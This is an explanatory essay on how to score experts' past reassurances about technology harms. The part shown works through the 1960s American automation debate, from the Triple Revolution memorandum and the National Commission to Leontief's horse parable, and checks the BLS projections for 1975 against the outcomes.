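# How past expert reassurances about automation, the internet and social media held up, and what they imply for AI risk

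## How can an expert's reassurance be scored?

In the early 1960s many Americans expected automation, meaning machines that work with little human attention, to put millions out of work. In the 1990s parents and legislators worried about what the internet would do to children and community life. Since the 2010s people have worried about social media's effects on teenagers and elections. Each time, some economists, psychologists, officials or company executives said the harm would not come, would be small, or would pass. We now have decades of evidence on automation and the early internet, and more than ten years of it on social media. We can therefore ask how well those reassurances held up, and whether the record should change how we treat the similar ones experts now give about artificial intelligence (AI).

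A reassurance is an expert's claim that a feared harm from a technology will not happen, or will be small or temporary. An alarm is a claim that the technology will cause serious harm. A well-known attempt to score predictions suggests that checking either kind of claim against events is hard. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions about the year 2009 as correct. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions from one of Kurzweil's books on a five-point scale from true to false. One group of volunteers chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their assessments and a second group in only 30%, while both found a little over a tenth impossible to decide. The gap comes partly from vague wording and partly from differences in where scorers thought one prediction ended and the next began. A scoring rule has to settle how to interpret vague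 wording and separate predictions before anyone looks at the results.

### Five things to establish first

The first step in scoring a reassurance is to establish exactly what it claimed. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* compares precise old forecasts with vague ones. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check because nobody specified how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Reassurances such as "no serious disruption" or "manageable" tend to be vague in the same way. A vague claim can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer, but often the readings give different answers.

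Scoring a reassurance also requires a horizon, the period over which the forecast is meant to hold. Frick (2014), in *Experts have no idea if robots will steal your job*, describes a Pew Research Center survey that set a clear one by asking whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Most reassurances give no date, and the choice of date can reverse the score. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, writing for the LSE, reviewed what economists said during the Industrial Revolution. Even optimists such as David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill allowed for short-term unemployment. Lasting mass unemployment did not follow, but by many estimates labourers' wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with what the new machines let them produce. A claim about "the long run" could therefore be correct but useless to anyone who heard it.

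Forecasting also gets harder further into the future. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, cite a study in which 38–39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14% at eleven years or more. Those forecasts were about what technology would do, so the rates may not apply to forecasts of harm. A prediction that nothing terrible will happen may well be easier to get right.

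Experts also attach conditions to their reassurances. *Pew Report on the Effect of Technology on Jobs* lists, among the hopeful arguments in the Pew survey, the claim that social, legal and regulatory structures would limit the damage. If governments never build those structures and the damage comes, that outcome does not refute the argument. Conditions added later could excuse any failed reassurance, so only those the expert stated at the time should count.

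The fourth thing is the population the claim covers. A claim about all workers in a country may not hold for miners, and a claim about the average teenager may not hold for one who is online all night. The fifth, and usually the hardest to establish, is what would have happened without the technology. If employment rises after machines arrive, the machines may have caused the rise, or it may have happened despite them.

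Once these five are known, a reassurance can receive one of four verdicts. It *held* if, within its horizon, for the people it covered and with its conditions met, the harm did not occur or was as small and brief as the expert said. It *held in part* if one separable piece came true and another did not. It *failed* if the harm reached a size the expert had ruled out and good evidence ties it to the technology. It is *unresolved* if the wording is too loose, the horizon has not passed, a condition was never met, or the evidence cannot separate the technology's effects from other causes. Experts seldom gave odds, so a verdict can show whether a claim came true but rarely whether the expert was overconfident. A tally of verdicts also depends on which cases someone thought to collect.

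### A town with new machines

An invented town has 10,000 adults, 6,000 of whom have jobs. Five hundred of these are compositors, who set type for printers and each earn $40,000 a year, the town's average. Then typesetting machines arrive. Five years later, 6,200 people have jobs. Of the original compositors, 200 still set type, for $30,000; another 200 work in warehouses, for $20,000; and 100 have no job and have given up looking. Their combined earnings have fallen from $20 million a year to $10 million.

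The town's average pay still rose, to about $40,900. Compositors were only one worker in twelve, and the other 5,500 workers each gained $2,000, which brought their average to $42,000. Those gains total $11 million, slightly more than the compositors lost. An expert who spoke only about the average was right, but the average did not show what happened to the compositors, who were the workers at risk.

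Now suppose a neighbouring town, identical except that it lacked the machines, went from 6,000 jobs to 6,300. If the comparison is fair, the first town has 100 fewer jobs than it would have had without the machines, even though its employment rose. Four experts who spoke before the machines came would score as follows.

| What the expert said | What happened within five years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
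| Employment in the town will not fall. | It rose from 6,000 to 6,200. | Held |
| The machines will not cost the town any jobs. | The neighbouring town gained 300 jobs and this one 200. | Failed |
| Compositors who leave the trade will find other work. | Of the 300 who left, 200 did. | Held in part |
| Compositors will be fine if the town pays to retrain them. | The town never paid. | Unresolved |

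All four reassurances would have sounded similar to a worried typesetter. The expert who promised only that employment would not fall still gets the verdict "held", because it would be unfair to mark anyone down for a promise they did not make. What the promise left out is also worth recording, but separately from the verdict.

Something close to this happened to American telephone operators. Between the wars, cities replaced the women who connected calls by hand with mechanical switching, but at different times, so researchers could later compare them. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the change did not reduce overall employment among later cohorts of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew. Women who were already operators did worse: ten years later, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. The study followed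 individual operators from one census to the next and compared them with working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood, in cities that did and did not automate (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Cato Institute). This is about as close as history comes to the neighbouring town, and most expert claims about technology have no comparison as good.

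### What the labour figures count

Productivity, a standard measure in arguments over automation, is output per hour of work. If a machine lets a compositor set twice as many pages in an hour, productivity has doubled, and whether compositors lose their jobs depends largely on whether customers want twice as many pages. Demand sometimes grows less than productivity, and farming is the usual example. According to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), farms needed fewer workers as they grew more productive, even with a growing population to feed.

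The unemployment rate doesn't count everyone without a job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, counts people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. Reading job advertisements without answering any doesn't count as actively looking. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. Someone without a job who stops looking is no longer counted among the unemployed or in the labour force. The labour force participation rate is the labour force as a share of the adult population outside institutions and the military.

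Suppose the invented town had 300 unemployed people before the machines and has 300 now. Its unemployment rate was 300 out of 6,300, or 4.8%, and is now 300 out of 6,500, or 4.6%. The rate fell because the 100 compositors who gave up looking for work are no longer counted. One of the Bureau's broader rates includes "discouraged" workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because, for example, they believe there is none for them. Iowa State University's *Why aren't citizens who have given up looking for work not included* calculates this rate by adding these workers to both the unemployed and the labour force. For the town, that makes 400 out of 6,600, or 6.1%. But a discouraged worker must have looked for a job in the past year, so a compositor who gave up two years ago is missing from the broader rate too.

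The participation rate falls when such people leave the labour force, unless enough others join as they leave. In the town it rose from 63% to 65%. In the United States it climbed from the 1960s as women took paid work, peaking at just over 67% around 2000, according to OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. Yet Akst reports in *Automation Anxiety* that the share of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%, though some of them had retired early. None of these measures registers a cut in pay, either. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, so the compositor who now works in the warehouse for half the old wage counts the same as before.

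### Who was speaking, and for how many

Experts speak from quite different positions. Academics usually publish their methods and answer to colleagues who are eager to find mistakes. Official commissions, like the one that reported on automation to President Johnson in 1966, have to agree on a text, which tends to moderate both fears and hopes. Executives often know the product best, but they also have an interest in defending it.

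*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can bias the evidence without falsifying any of it. It can publish flattering results and withhold others, or fund academics who already favor its position. Standards of proof can also shift. When researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, measured benefits to well-being, they accepted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration looked for harms around the 2020 US election and applied a stricter correction. A 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant under that correction, but would have been under the looser standard. The correction was good practice for a study that tests many outcomes at once, but readers should be concerned that the standard was stricter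 for harms than for benefits.

Academic and company speakers are also harder to tell apart than job titles suggest. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. In 49% of them, an author had recently been funded by, worked for or collaborated with a platform company, and the tie was close enough that the journal's own rules called for disclosure. Only 20% of the papers gave any sign of a tie. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and they were about as common in papers on mental health as in the rest. A claim gets the same verdict whoever made it, but the speaker affects how much the reassurance was worth at the time, since a company can be expected to deny harm whether or not its product is harmful.

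Surveys can also distinguish one expert's opinion from a consensus in the profession. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, studied a panel of prominent American economists and counted a question as settled if no one took the opposite side, a strict test that 32 of 80 questions passed. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021), in *Consensus among economists 2020*, use several tests, one of which requires at least 67% on one side. The panel that Gordon and Dahl had studied voted on automation in February 2014, and the Clark Center's *Robots* lists every vote. Of 45 members, 34 agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States and one disagreed, so the result meets the 67% test but fails the strict one by a single vote. Asked whether information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, 15 agreed, 9 disagreed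 and 13 were uncertain. The panel therefore had a consensus about automation's past effect on the number of jobs but not about its effect on pay, and anyone who presented that consensus as a forecast was adding their own prediction.

Gordon and Dahl also found that agreement depends heavily on how much research exists. Economists answered "uncertain" 25 percentage points less often on questions with a large literature than on questions with none. That is a reason to distrust any consensus announced in the first years of a technology, when little research exists. No comparable poll exists for the 1960s, since this line of surveys began only in 1976. That leaves the written record, but Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that the exact statement one wants to test may appear nowhere in the literature. They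 add that people have used the label "true expert" to keep important voices out of a debate. A claim that "economists agreed" in 1964 therefore deserves less trust than the same claim about 2014.

### Harmless, or merely unsuccessful

Some reassurances are only about how fast a technology will advance. The Pew survey's list of hopeful arguments includes one of these, that the technology will not advance enough within ten years to make much difference to the job market. The list also includes the argument that technology creates new jobs and industries as it displaces old ones. Both are reassuring, but only the argument about new jobs covers what happens if the machines work.

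In the invented town, an economist tells the compositors that they will find other jobs, and an engineer tells them that the typesetting machine will always jam. We need evidence on the machine's performance and sales to score the engineer, and on the compositors' work and pay to score the economist. If the machine does keep jamming, the engineer was right and the economist's claim is never tested. If it works, the engineer was wrong, even if every compositor finds a better job, because the engineer's claim was only about the machine. The compositors who believed the engineer would also have had the least reason to learn another trade.

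## What did experts say about automation in the 1960s?

American unemployment was about 3% when the Korean War ended in 1953. It then rose and fell with the business cycle, but each recovery left it higher than the one before. Gardner Ackley, then a member of the President's Council of Economic Advisers, noted that unemployment had averaged 6.0% since 1957 and had not dipped below 5.0% in any of the previous 66 months. During the same years, factories were installing self-regulating machines and offices were buying computers. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1960), Kennedy said that automation offered new prosperity but also carried a "dark menace" of unemployment and poverty. By the middle of the decade, according to the historian Andrew Meade McGee's *Confronting Automation*, a growing "automation panic" had gripped the press and the public.

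The most sweeping alarm came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which sent President Johnson a memorandum in March of that year. The 26 people who signed the covering letter included the chemist Linus Pauling, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, the writer on poverty Michael Harrington, the publisher of *Scientific American*, a retired brigadier general, an auto worker and the president of Students for a Democratic Society. Few were economists. Myrdal added that he agreed with the statement broadly, "though not entirely so".

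"The Triple Revolution" described revolutions in nuclear weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. Its signers were most concerned with cybernation, which they thought would bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. They worried mainly about incomes, because most people can buy goods only if somebody pays them to work. If machines replaced these workers, they could no longer afford what the machines made, so goods would go unsold and still more people would lose their jobs. The signers therefore wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a matter of right. They gave no date, but expected a crisis to force radical measures "in the very near future".

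The committee cited as evidence growth in output per hour of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the postwar average. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted jobs and lacked them, twice the official figure, which left out many who had stopped looking. It also calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. But three years is a short period, and output per hour usually rises quickly as an economy comes out of a recession. The unemployment figures also could not show whether machines had taken the work or people and governments had simply spent too little.

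### The case that spending was the problem

In July 1962, MIT economist Robert Solow argued against those who predicted a second industrial revolution, in an essay that *Technology Review* later excerpted as *52 Years Ago* (2014). Even if they were right about the machines, he saw no danger of mass technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears. But he also rejected what he called the "Pollyanna position" that such changes go smoothly by themselves. He warned that people who had spent a lifetime building up one skill could suddenly find it worthless. The harm to them could be very great, and he wanted society to bear part of the burden through retraining or tax relief. He called these "problems of adjustment, not of catastrophe". Solow ruled out the possibility that automation could make it impossible for everyone to find a job while people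 still wanted more goods, but he did not promise that everyone would find one.

The Council of Economic Advisers explained what he left open by blaming weak aggregate demand (total spending on goods and services). If spending does not keep up with productivity, an economy will lose jobs even when its technology is ordinary. Time's *The Economy* reported an early round of this argument in 1961. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought much of the unemployment was structural, meaning that the jobless lacked the skills for the available jobs or lived in the wrong places. He warned that trying to cure it with heavy spending would cause inflation. The Council replied that the "real cause" of the weak labour market was "inadequate demand".

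Walter Heller, the Council's chairman, gave the fullest version of its argument to senators in October 1963, in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower*. *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979) later summarised it carefully, although Charles Killingsworth had been the Council's leading opponent. The Council accepted that structural change put people out of work, but denied that this kind of unemployment had grown since the Second World War. It argued that "fiscal drag" had grown instead, meaning that in each recovery tax revenue rose faster than government spending and cut growth short before everyone was back at work. It said a tax cut, which eventually came to $13 billion, would bring unemployment down to 4%, and the groups with the most unemployment would gain the most. If employers then ran short of particular skills, they would train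 people, as the Council said they always had. Federal spending on the main training programme was about a hundredth of the tax cut, and the Council did not object.

The Council was somewhat less single-minded than its critics claimed. Ackley gave an address on *Automation and Unemployment* at the University of Michigan in April 1964, about two weeks after the Triple Revolution memorandum. A year later another member, Otto Eckstein, testified at the hearings published as the U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965). Eckstein said that government needed training and job-matching as well as more demand. He thought that if there were enough jobs in total, teenagers would end up employed "in due time", but perhaps after an unnecessary delay.

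In August 1965, the sociologist Daniel Bell answered the Triple Revolution group in "The Bogey of Automation", an essay in The New York Review of Books. He argued that automation was not a radical break from earlier mechanization and that no one could prove technological change was accelerating. He agreed that unemployment was a serious problem, but said automation had not caused it.

Bell cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries to show how little the machines could do. It found no likelihood of computers in 16 of the industries over the coming decade, and found that six more would use them only in their offices. The other 14 might use them to control production, but eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized. Bell also cited productivity figures. Output per hour in the private economy had risen 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and 3%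 a year since the war, but the fastest gains were on farms, where surplus workers had left for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing the postwar figure was only 2.5%. Productivity was a better test than a list of impressive machines, though Bell himself called it a gross measure, and an average over nearly twenty years would barely show a change that began in 1960. Leon Keyserling, a former chairman of the Council who agreed with Bell on the main point, made this objection about averaging in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He thought the faster gains of the most recent years were likely to last.

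Bell also gave the example of a growing employer, the federal government. Over three years, computers had displaced 1,628 of its 1,325,000 employees, and no more than 2% of those displaced, about 30 people, had lost their jobs. But in printing, he wrote, computers that replaced typesetting machines threatened "an entire craft" with extinction. He said unions there should bargain to let the trade shrink only as fast as its members retired.

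### How the Commission accounted for unemployment

In August 1964, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress to study the question, and the Commission published *Technology and the American Economy* in 1966. The Commission's fourteen members included union leaders, company executives, Solow and Bell. Bell was already a member when he published "The Bogey of Automation", so the Commission's agreement with him and Solow does not independently confirm their views. Another member, Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM, joined in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them.

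The Commission called technology a major factor in why particular workers lost their jobs, but it blamed "passive public policy" for a decade of high general unemployment. People alarmed about automation had treated these as one problem.

It supported this with some simple accounting. Suppose output per hour rises 3% in a year. Firms can then make last year's goods with about 3% fewer hours of work, so output has to grow 3% just to keep the same people busy. If the labour force also grows by 1%, output has to grow 4%. If the average worker's hours fall by half a percent, the work goes round a few more people, and 3.5% is enough. In yearly percentages, this comes to roughly:

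Change in the unemployment rate ≈ productivity growth + labour force growth − fall in hours − output growth

Unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the first three terms combined.

The years 1953 to 1960 caused the alarm. The labour force grew 1.5% a year, hours fell by 0.3 to 0.4% a year, and output grew 2.4% a year, less than half its rate in the previous six years. The Commission estimated that productivity grew 3.2% a year in the private economy, or 2.8% with government employees included, but these are trends for 1947 to 1965 and should not be used to calculate the change in unemployment from 1953 to 1960. At 2.8%, output would have had to grow almost 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising, and the shortfall of about 1.5 points a year would have added more than ten points to the unemployment rate by 1960. The rate actually rose from 2.9% to 5.6%, or about 0.4 points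 a year.

That matches a figure the Commission itself gave. Using recorded productivity growth, it calculated that an extra 0.4% a year of output would have kept unemployment from rising. That implies productivity grew by only about 1.6 or 1.7% a year over the period. This casts some doubt on the Commission's remark that productivity was rising faster than usual in the late 1950s, and much more on the alarm about automation. If machines had been replacing workers at a revolutionary pace, output per hour should have risen sharply, but it grew more slowly than its postwar trend.

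But the 0.4% is probably too low, because firms tend to keep more workers than they need in slack times, so productivity would have risen with sales. The accounting also shows how much output would have been enough but not why output fell short, so it doesn't rule out a lack of skilled workers as the cause. The Commission's better evidence was that unemployment fell from 5.4% when Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964 to about 4% two years later.

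### Claims that later events could test

The Commission made claims about both machines and workers. On machines, it accepted that technical progress had sped up and might speed up more, but it expected no "sharp break" in the next decade. It forecast that productivity in the whole economy would not grow substantially faster than 2.8% a year.

The commission felt able to look ten years ahead because of studies of past inventions. From these it estimated that a major discovery might take as long as 14 years to reach its first commercial use, and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy. Anything that would matter much by 1975 should therefore have been on sale, or close to it, in 1966. Bell, who previewed this finding in The New York Review of Books, added the 14 and five years together and concluded that no technology still unknown was likely to be important before 1985. The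 evidence was thin, since one study, by Frank Lynn, covered 20 innovations and another, by Edwin Mansfield, covered 12. Lynn also found that the time from discovery to commercial product had dropped from 37 years at the start of the century to 24 between the wars and 14 after 1945. If that decline was real, there was no obvious reason for it to stop at 14. Still, it was unusual for an official body to make a forecast that a single fast invention could have discredited.

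The Commission's best-known line about workers was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The most natural reading is that total employment would keep growing if total spending did. The Commission published alongside it a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that jobs would grow from 70.4 million in 1964 to 88.7 million in 1975. The line did not mean that everyone who lost a job would get an equally good one, since the Commission wrote in the same chapter that a lower wage was a likely result of displacement even in the best circumstances.

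The Bureau also projected that demand for less skilled workers would not fall over those eleven years, but that it would shrink as a share of total demand.

| Type of work | Jobs in 1964 (millions) | Projected for 1975 (millions) | Share of all jobs, 1964 to 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers outside farms and mines | 3.6 | 3.7 | 5.2% to 4.2% |
| Operatives, such as machine operators | 12.9 | 14.8 | 18.4% to 16.7% |
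| Service workers | 9.3 | 12.5 | 13.2% to 14.1% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 6.3% to 3.9% |
| Professional and technical workers | 8.6 | 13.2 | 12.2% to 14.9% |

A projection like this estimates the number of jobs but not their wages, which became the subject of much of the later debate about automation.

The Bureau based its projections on the Commission's assumption that government would not again let demand grow slowly, and took 3% unemployment in 1975 as given. This was a demanding assumption. The Commission expected the labour force to grow 1.9% a year, so output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to stop unemployment rising. It admitted that the American economy had "seldom, if ever" grown faster than 3.5% for long.

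The Commission also wrote that if unemployment did creep up, the fault would lie with public policy, not technology. This claim is hard to test on its own because it assigns the blame for any bad outcome in advance, but the Commission's productivity forecast makes it testable. If unemployment had risen while productivity rose sharply, the Commission would have been wrong about technology, whatever Congress had done about taxes.

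### Public jobs and an income floor

People who quote the Commission as a reassurance tend to leave out the rest of the volume. In the first chapter, the Commission rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make jobs obsolete, but it just as firmly rejected the "complacency" of denying that technology caused serious social problems. It described the fall in farm employment, from 8.2 million people in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, as the most profound displacement. It wrote that too many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto".

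The Commission also made gloomy forecasts. Unemployment among nonwhite workers was 9.8% in 1964, about twice the white rate. The Commission warned that if nonwhite workers still held the same share of each occupation in 1975, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate. Even if they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would be about two and a half times the national rate. The Commission also warned that young people would find too few openings unless employers changed whom they hired.

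The Commission first proposed raising demand to bring unemployment down to 3.5% or lower by the beginning of 1967, and it refused to regard even 3% as a final goal. It also proposed government-funded jobs, in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, for people whom employers would still pass over. The program would start with about 500,000 jobs, at a cost of perhaps $2 billion, and grow over five years. The Commission wanted a minimum income for those who could not work at all, and it asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set level. It also called for better unemployment insurance, more training, and help for families who had to move to find work.

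"The Triple Revolution" had also called for an income guarantee, but on the grounds that work was disappearing. The Commission wanted one because some people are old, ill or raising children alone, and because a country with rising productivity could afford to support them.

Three union leaders on the Commission, Joseph Beirne, Albert Hayes and Walter Reuther, and two other members signed the volume but regretted that it lacked a "tone of urgency". They agreed that the next decade's problems were economically solvable, but thought the obstacles were "essentially political". This was shrewd, because the volume's reassurance depended entirely on what Congress and the President would do. Two more members, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, complained that their colleagues had dwelt too much on technology's problems and too little on its benefits.

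### Killingsworth and the "twist"

Killingsworth, a labour economist at Michigan State University, thought the Council and the Commission had misread the labour market. In his later account, the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labour away from people with little schooling and towards people with a lot of it. Workers had adapted, but too slowly, so unemployment rose among the less educated while it fell among the better educated. He accepted that fiscal drag was part of the problem, but thought extra spending would mostly create jobs for people who already had skills. He expected shortages of those people to push up prices before unemployment fell to 4%.

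Ben Seligman, an economist for a retail workers' union and a signer of the Triple Revolution, made a similar case in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. The industries shedding workers, such as cars, steel and food processing, were mature, and he doubted that a tax cut would raise their sales enough to bring the lost jobs back. He also had little faith in retraining. The main federal programme had trained 27,500 unemployed people in 1963, and only 17,000 of them had used the training.

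The Commission answered by describing the labor market as a queue of workers. Employers start at the front, with the people they most want, and stop when they have enough. They often use schooling as a rough way to rank people, even when the job does not need it, so the least educated end up at the back. These workers are the ones without jobs when demand is weak, but that does not mean they are incapable of working. On this view, retraining can move one person up the queue without shortening it. Nat Weinberg of the auto workers' union told the U.S. Congress in 1965 that training the unskilled while demand was low might only add to the number of unemployed people classed as semiskilled.

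The less educated should gain little from a boom if Killingsworth was right, and the most if the Commission was. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among high school graduates with no further education, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. These figures favour the Commission's account, though they cover only one year. Solow had also found that unemployment did not become more uneven across regions, occupations or industries during the 1950s, as Bell reported in The New York Review of Books.

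Killingsworth objected that his opponents kept testing a claim nobody had made. The study they cited most often, which began as a 1961 staff paper for a congressional committee, looked for a sudden rise in structural unemployment after mid-1957, when demand was supposedly adequate. He had argued that the change was gradual and visible when the data were broken down by education, and he considered the official occupational categories too crude to detect it. His objection to that study is fair, but it does not refute the 1965 figures, which were broken down by education.

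Killingsworth also disputed the other side's favourite example, that wars had always found work for everybody. He told Congress that civilian employment had been lower in 1945 than in 1942, and argued that the war had changed the kind of work the country wanted done, with a huge shift into ships, aircraft and guns. Garth Mangum, the Commission's executive secretary, was convinced that demand alone could employ everyone who wanted a job. But he conceded at the same hearing that this would work only if the public put up with the inflation, and that past experience suggested it would not. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about how far demand could increase before prices rose sharply.

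Unemployment fell below 4%, and most economists considered the debate settled. But Killingsworth argued in 1979 that the Vietnam draft, new definitions of unemployment and government job programmes explained about three-quarters of the drop.

### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief reviewed the Commission's work in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. His objection was more fundamental than Killingsworth's because it would hold even if every worker were well educated.

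Leontief asked readers to consider horses, whose number in the United States grew until 1910, when there were about 20 million. Judging by the output of oats per horse, their standard of living had risen too, and the yearly working hours of farm animals had begun to fall. Leontief imagined a National (Horse) Commission meeting in 1907, when a few cars were already on the roads. Its staff would have extended the past trend and calculated how much demand had to grow to keep the rising number of horses employed. They might even have predicted more farm work for horses, since nobody had yet seen a tractor. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced horses. Measured output per horse would have soared as farms produced more with fewer horses, but no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs.

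Leontief's parable is a criticism of the Commission's method, which treats labour as something the economy will always need more of as long as total spending rises fast enough. That had been true of horses for a very long time, but it stopped being true. Leontief wrote that the same "conceivably could" happen to people, but that voters would never allow it. He had some support from David Ricardo, one of the optimists of the Industrial Revolution, who at first believed that machines would benefit every class but concluded in 1821 that they were "often very injurious" to labourers.

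In his exchange of letters the year before, Bell had already passed on Herbert Simon's answer to this kind of argument. Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, believed that computers would learn to do remarkable things but expected no economic upheaval. He argued that people would keep working even if machines were better at everything, because firms do best by using machines where their advantage is greatest. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

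Simon's reasoning does show that there will be something for people to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. In 1930, horses were also still better at some things than at others, but the work they could do was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

For Leontief, the important question was how a country divides its income between wage workers and the owners of machines, land and other capital. He remarked that horses that owned stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the working horses had lost their places. He accused the Commission of ignoring this question because its members were determined to agree no matter what, and even of avoiding the words "technological unemployment". The second charge is not quite right, since the phrase appears near the start of the Commission's chapter on unemployment. The first is fairer, because the Commission discussed poverty and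 welfare at length but did not ask whether new machines might lower workers' share of income.

Leontief nevertheless praised the Commission's recommendations as "imaginative and comprehensive", and singled out the negative income tax as the most radical. He thought minimum income payments, if the country took them seriously, could by themselves make up for any fall in labour's share of income caused by labour-saving machines.

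## Did the mass unemployment that people feared arrive?

In 1975, 8.5% of the American labour force was unemployed, the highest rate since 1941. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had assumed 3% unemployment in the projections for that year that it made for the Commission. The country was just coming out of its worst recession since the 1930s, but anyone who checked in 1975 could easily have blamed machines and concluded that the people alarmed about automation had been right.

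The Bureau's own counts for 1974 and 1975 are set beside the projections here, in millions of people except for the first row.

| | Projected for 1975 | Actual, 1974 | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 3% (assumed) | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Everyone employed | 88.7 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| Manufacturing employees | 19.7 | 20.1 | 18.3 |
| Operatives, such as machine operators | 14.8 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
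| Labourers outside farms and mines | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Service workers | 12.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Clerical workers | 14.6 | 15.0 | 15.1 |
| Professional and technical workers | 13.2 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

### Recession or machines?

The figures for 1974 help to separate the effects of the recession from those of other factors. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, used 1974 to score a later set of the Bureau's projections for 1975, because it was closer to the tight labour market the Bureau had assumed. The Bureau had allowed for this problem in 1966 by using "1975" to mean any year in the mid-1970s when its assumptions held, according to a passage quoted by Rosenthal (1999) in *The quality of BLS projections*. No such year came, as the lowest unemployment rate of the mid-1970s was 4.9%, in 1973.

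The Bureau's projection of 88.7 million people in work was 3.9 million too high, an error of less than 5%. With the 3% unemployment it assumed, that projection implies a labour force of about 91.4 million. The actual labour force in 1975 was about 92.6 million, so the Bureau had underestimated how many people would want to work. Its total was too high only because so many of them could not find jobs. At 3% unemployment, about 89.8 million people would have been working, a million more than the Bureau projected.

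According to Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, the Bureau underestimated the 1980 labour force in all four of its projections, mostly because more women took paid work than it expected.

The timing makes it unlikely that machines caused the unemployment. The rate jumped from 4.9% to 8.5% in two years, after oil prices had roughly quadrupled and spending had dropped. By 1979 it was back to 5.8%, even though employers had kept their machines. A wave of automation would also have raised productivity quickly, but output per hour rose by only about 2% a year from 1965 to 1975, well below the Commission's forecast of 2.8%.

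The recession explains the Bureau's error about manufacturing and roughly half its error about operatives, but not every error about particular jobs. Manufacturing already employed more people in 1974 than the Bureau had projected for 1975, then lost about 1.8 million jobs in a year. The Bureau had expected nearly 2 million more operatives in 1975 than in 1964. There were no more in 1975, but about a million of the expected additional jobs had existed in 1974. Some of the rest would probably have existed too if unemployment in 1974 had been 3%.

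The Bureau projected a loss of 900,000 farm jobs, but the actual loss was about 1.5 million. The recession explains very little of this, because most of the loss had happened by 1974. The number of labourers, the people who dug, carried and loaded, grew by half a million between 1964 and 1975 despite the recession, though the Bureau had expected it to barely change.

### The jobs the Bureau got wrong

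The Bureau has checked its projections regularly since then. Rosenthal, one of its associate commissioners, scored five sets made between 1960 and the mid-1980s. One of them, for 1960 to 1975, was closely related to the Commission's. The Bureau projected that total employment would grow by 33%, and it grew by 31%. Rosenthal could check only 76 of the 162 detailed occupations in that set, because the government had changed how it classified jobs. Of those 76, 84% had moved in the direction the Bureau projected. The average error was 21%, and errors were much larger for small occupations than for big ones.

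Judging an average error of 21% requires a comparison, usually with a simple extrapolation of past trends, which takes no knowledge of technology. Max Carey of the Bureau found in the *Monthly Labor Review* (1980) that its projections for 1975 had beaten the alternatives. For 1980, however, Carey and Kasunic found in *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* that extrapolation came closer for 46 of 64 occupations. Extrapolation also made some very large errors, so when they gave more weight to bigger occupations, the Bureau did slightly better, with an average error of 14.1% against 15.1%.

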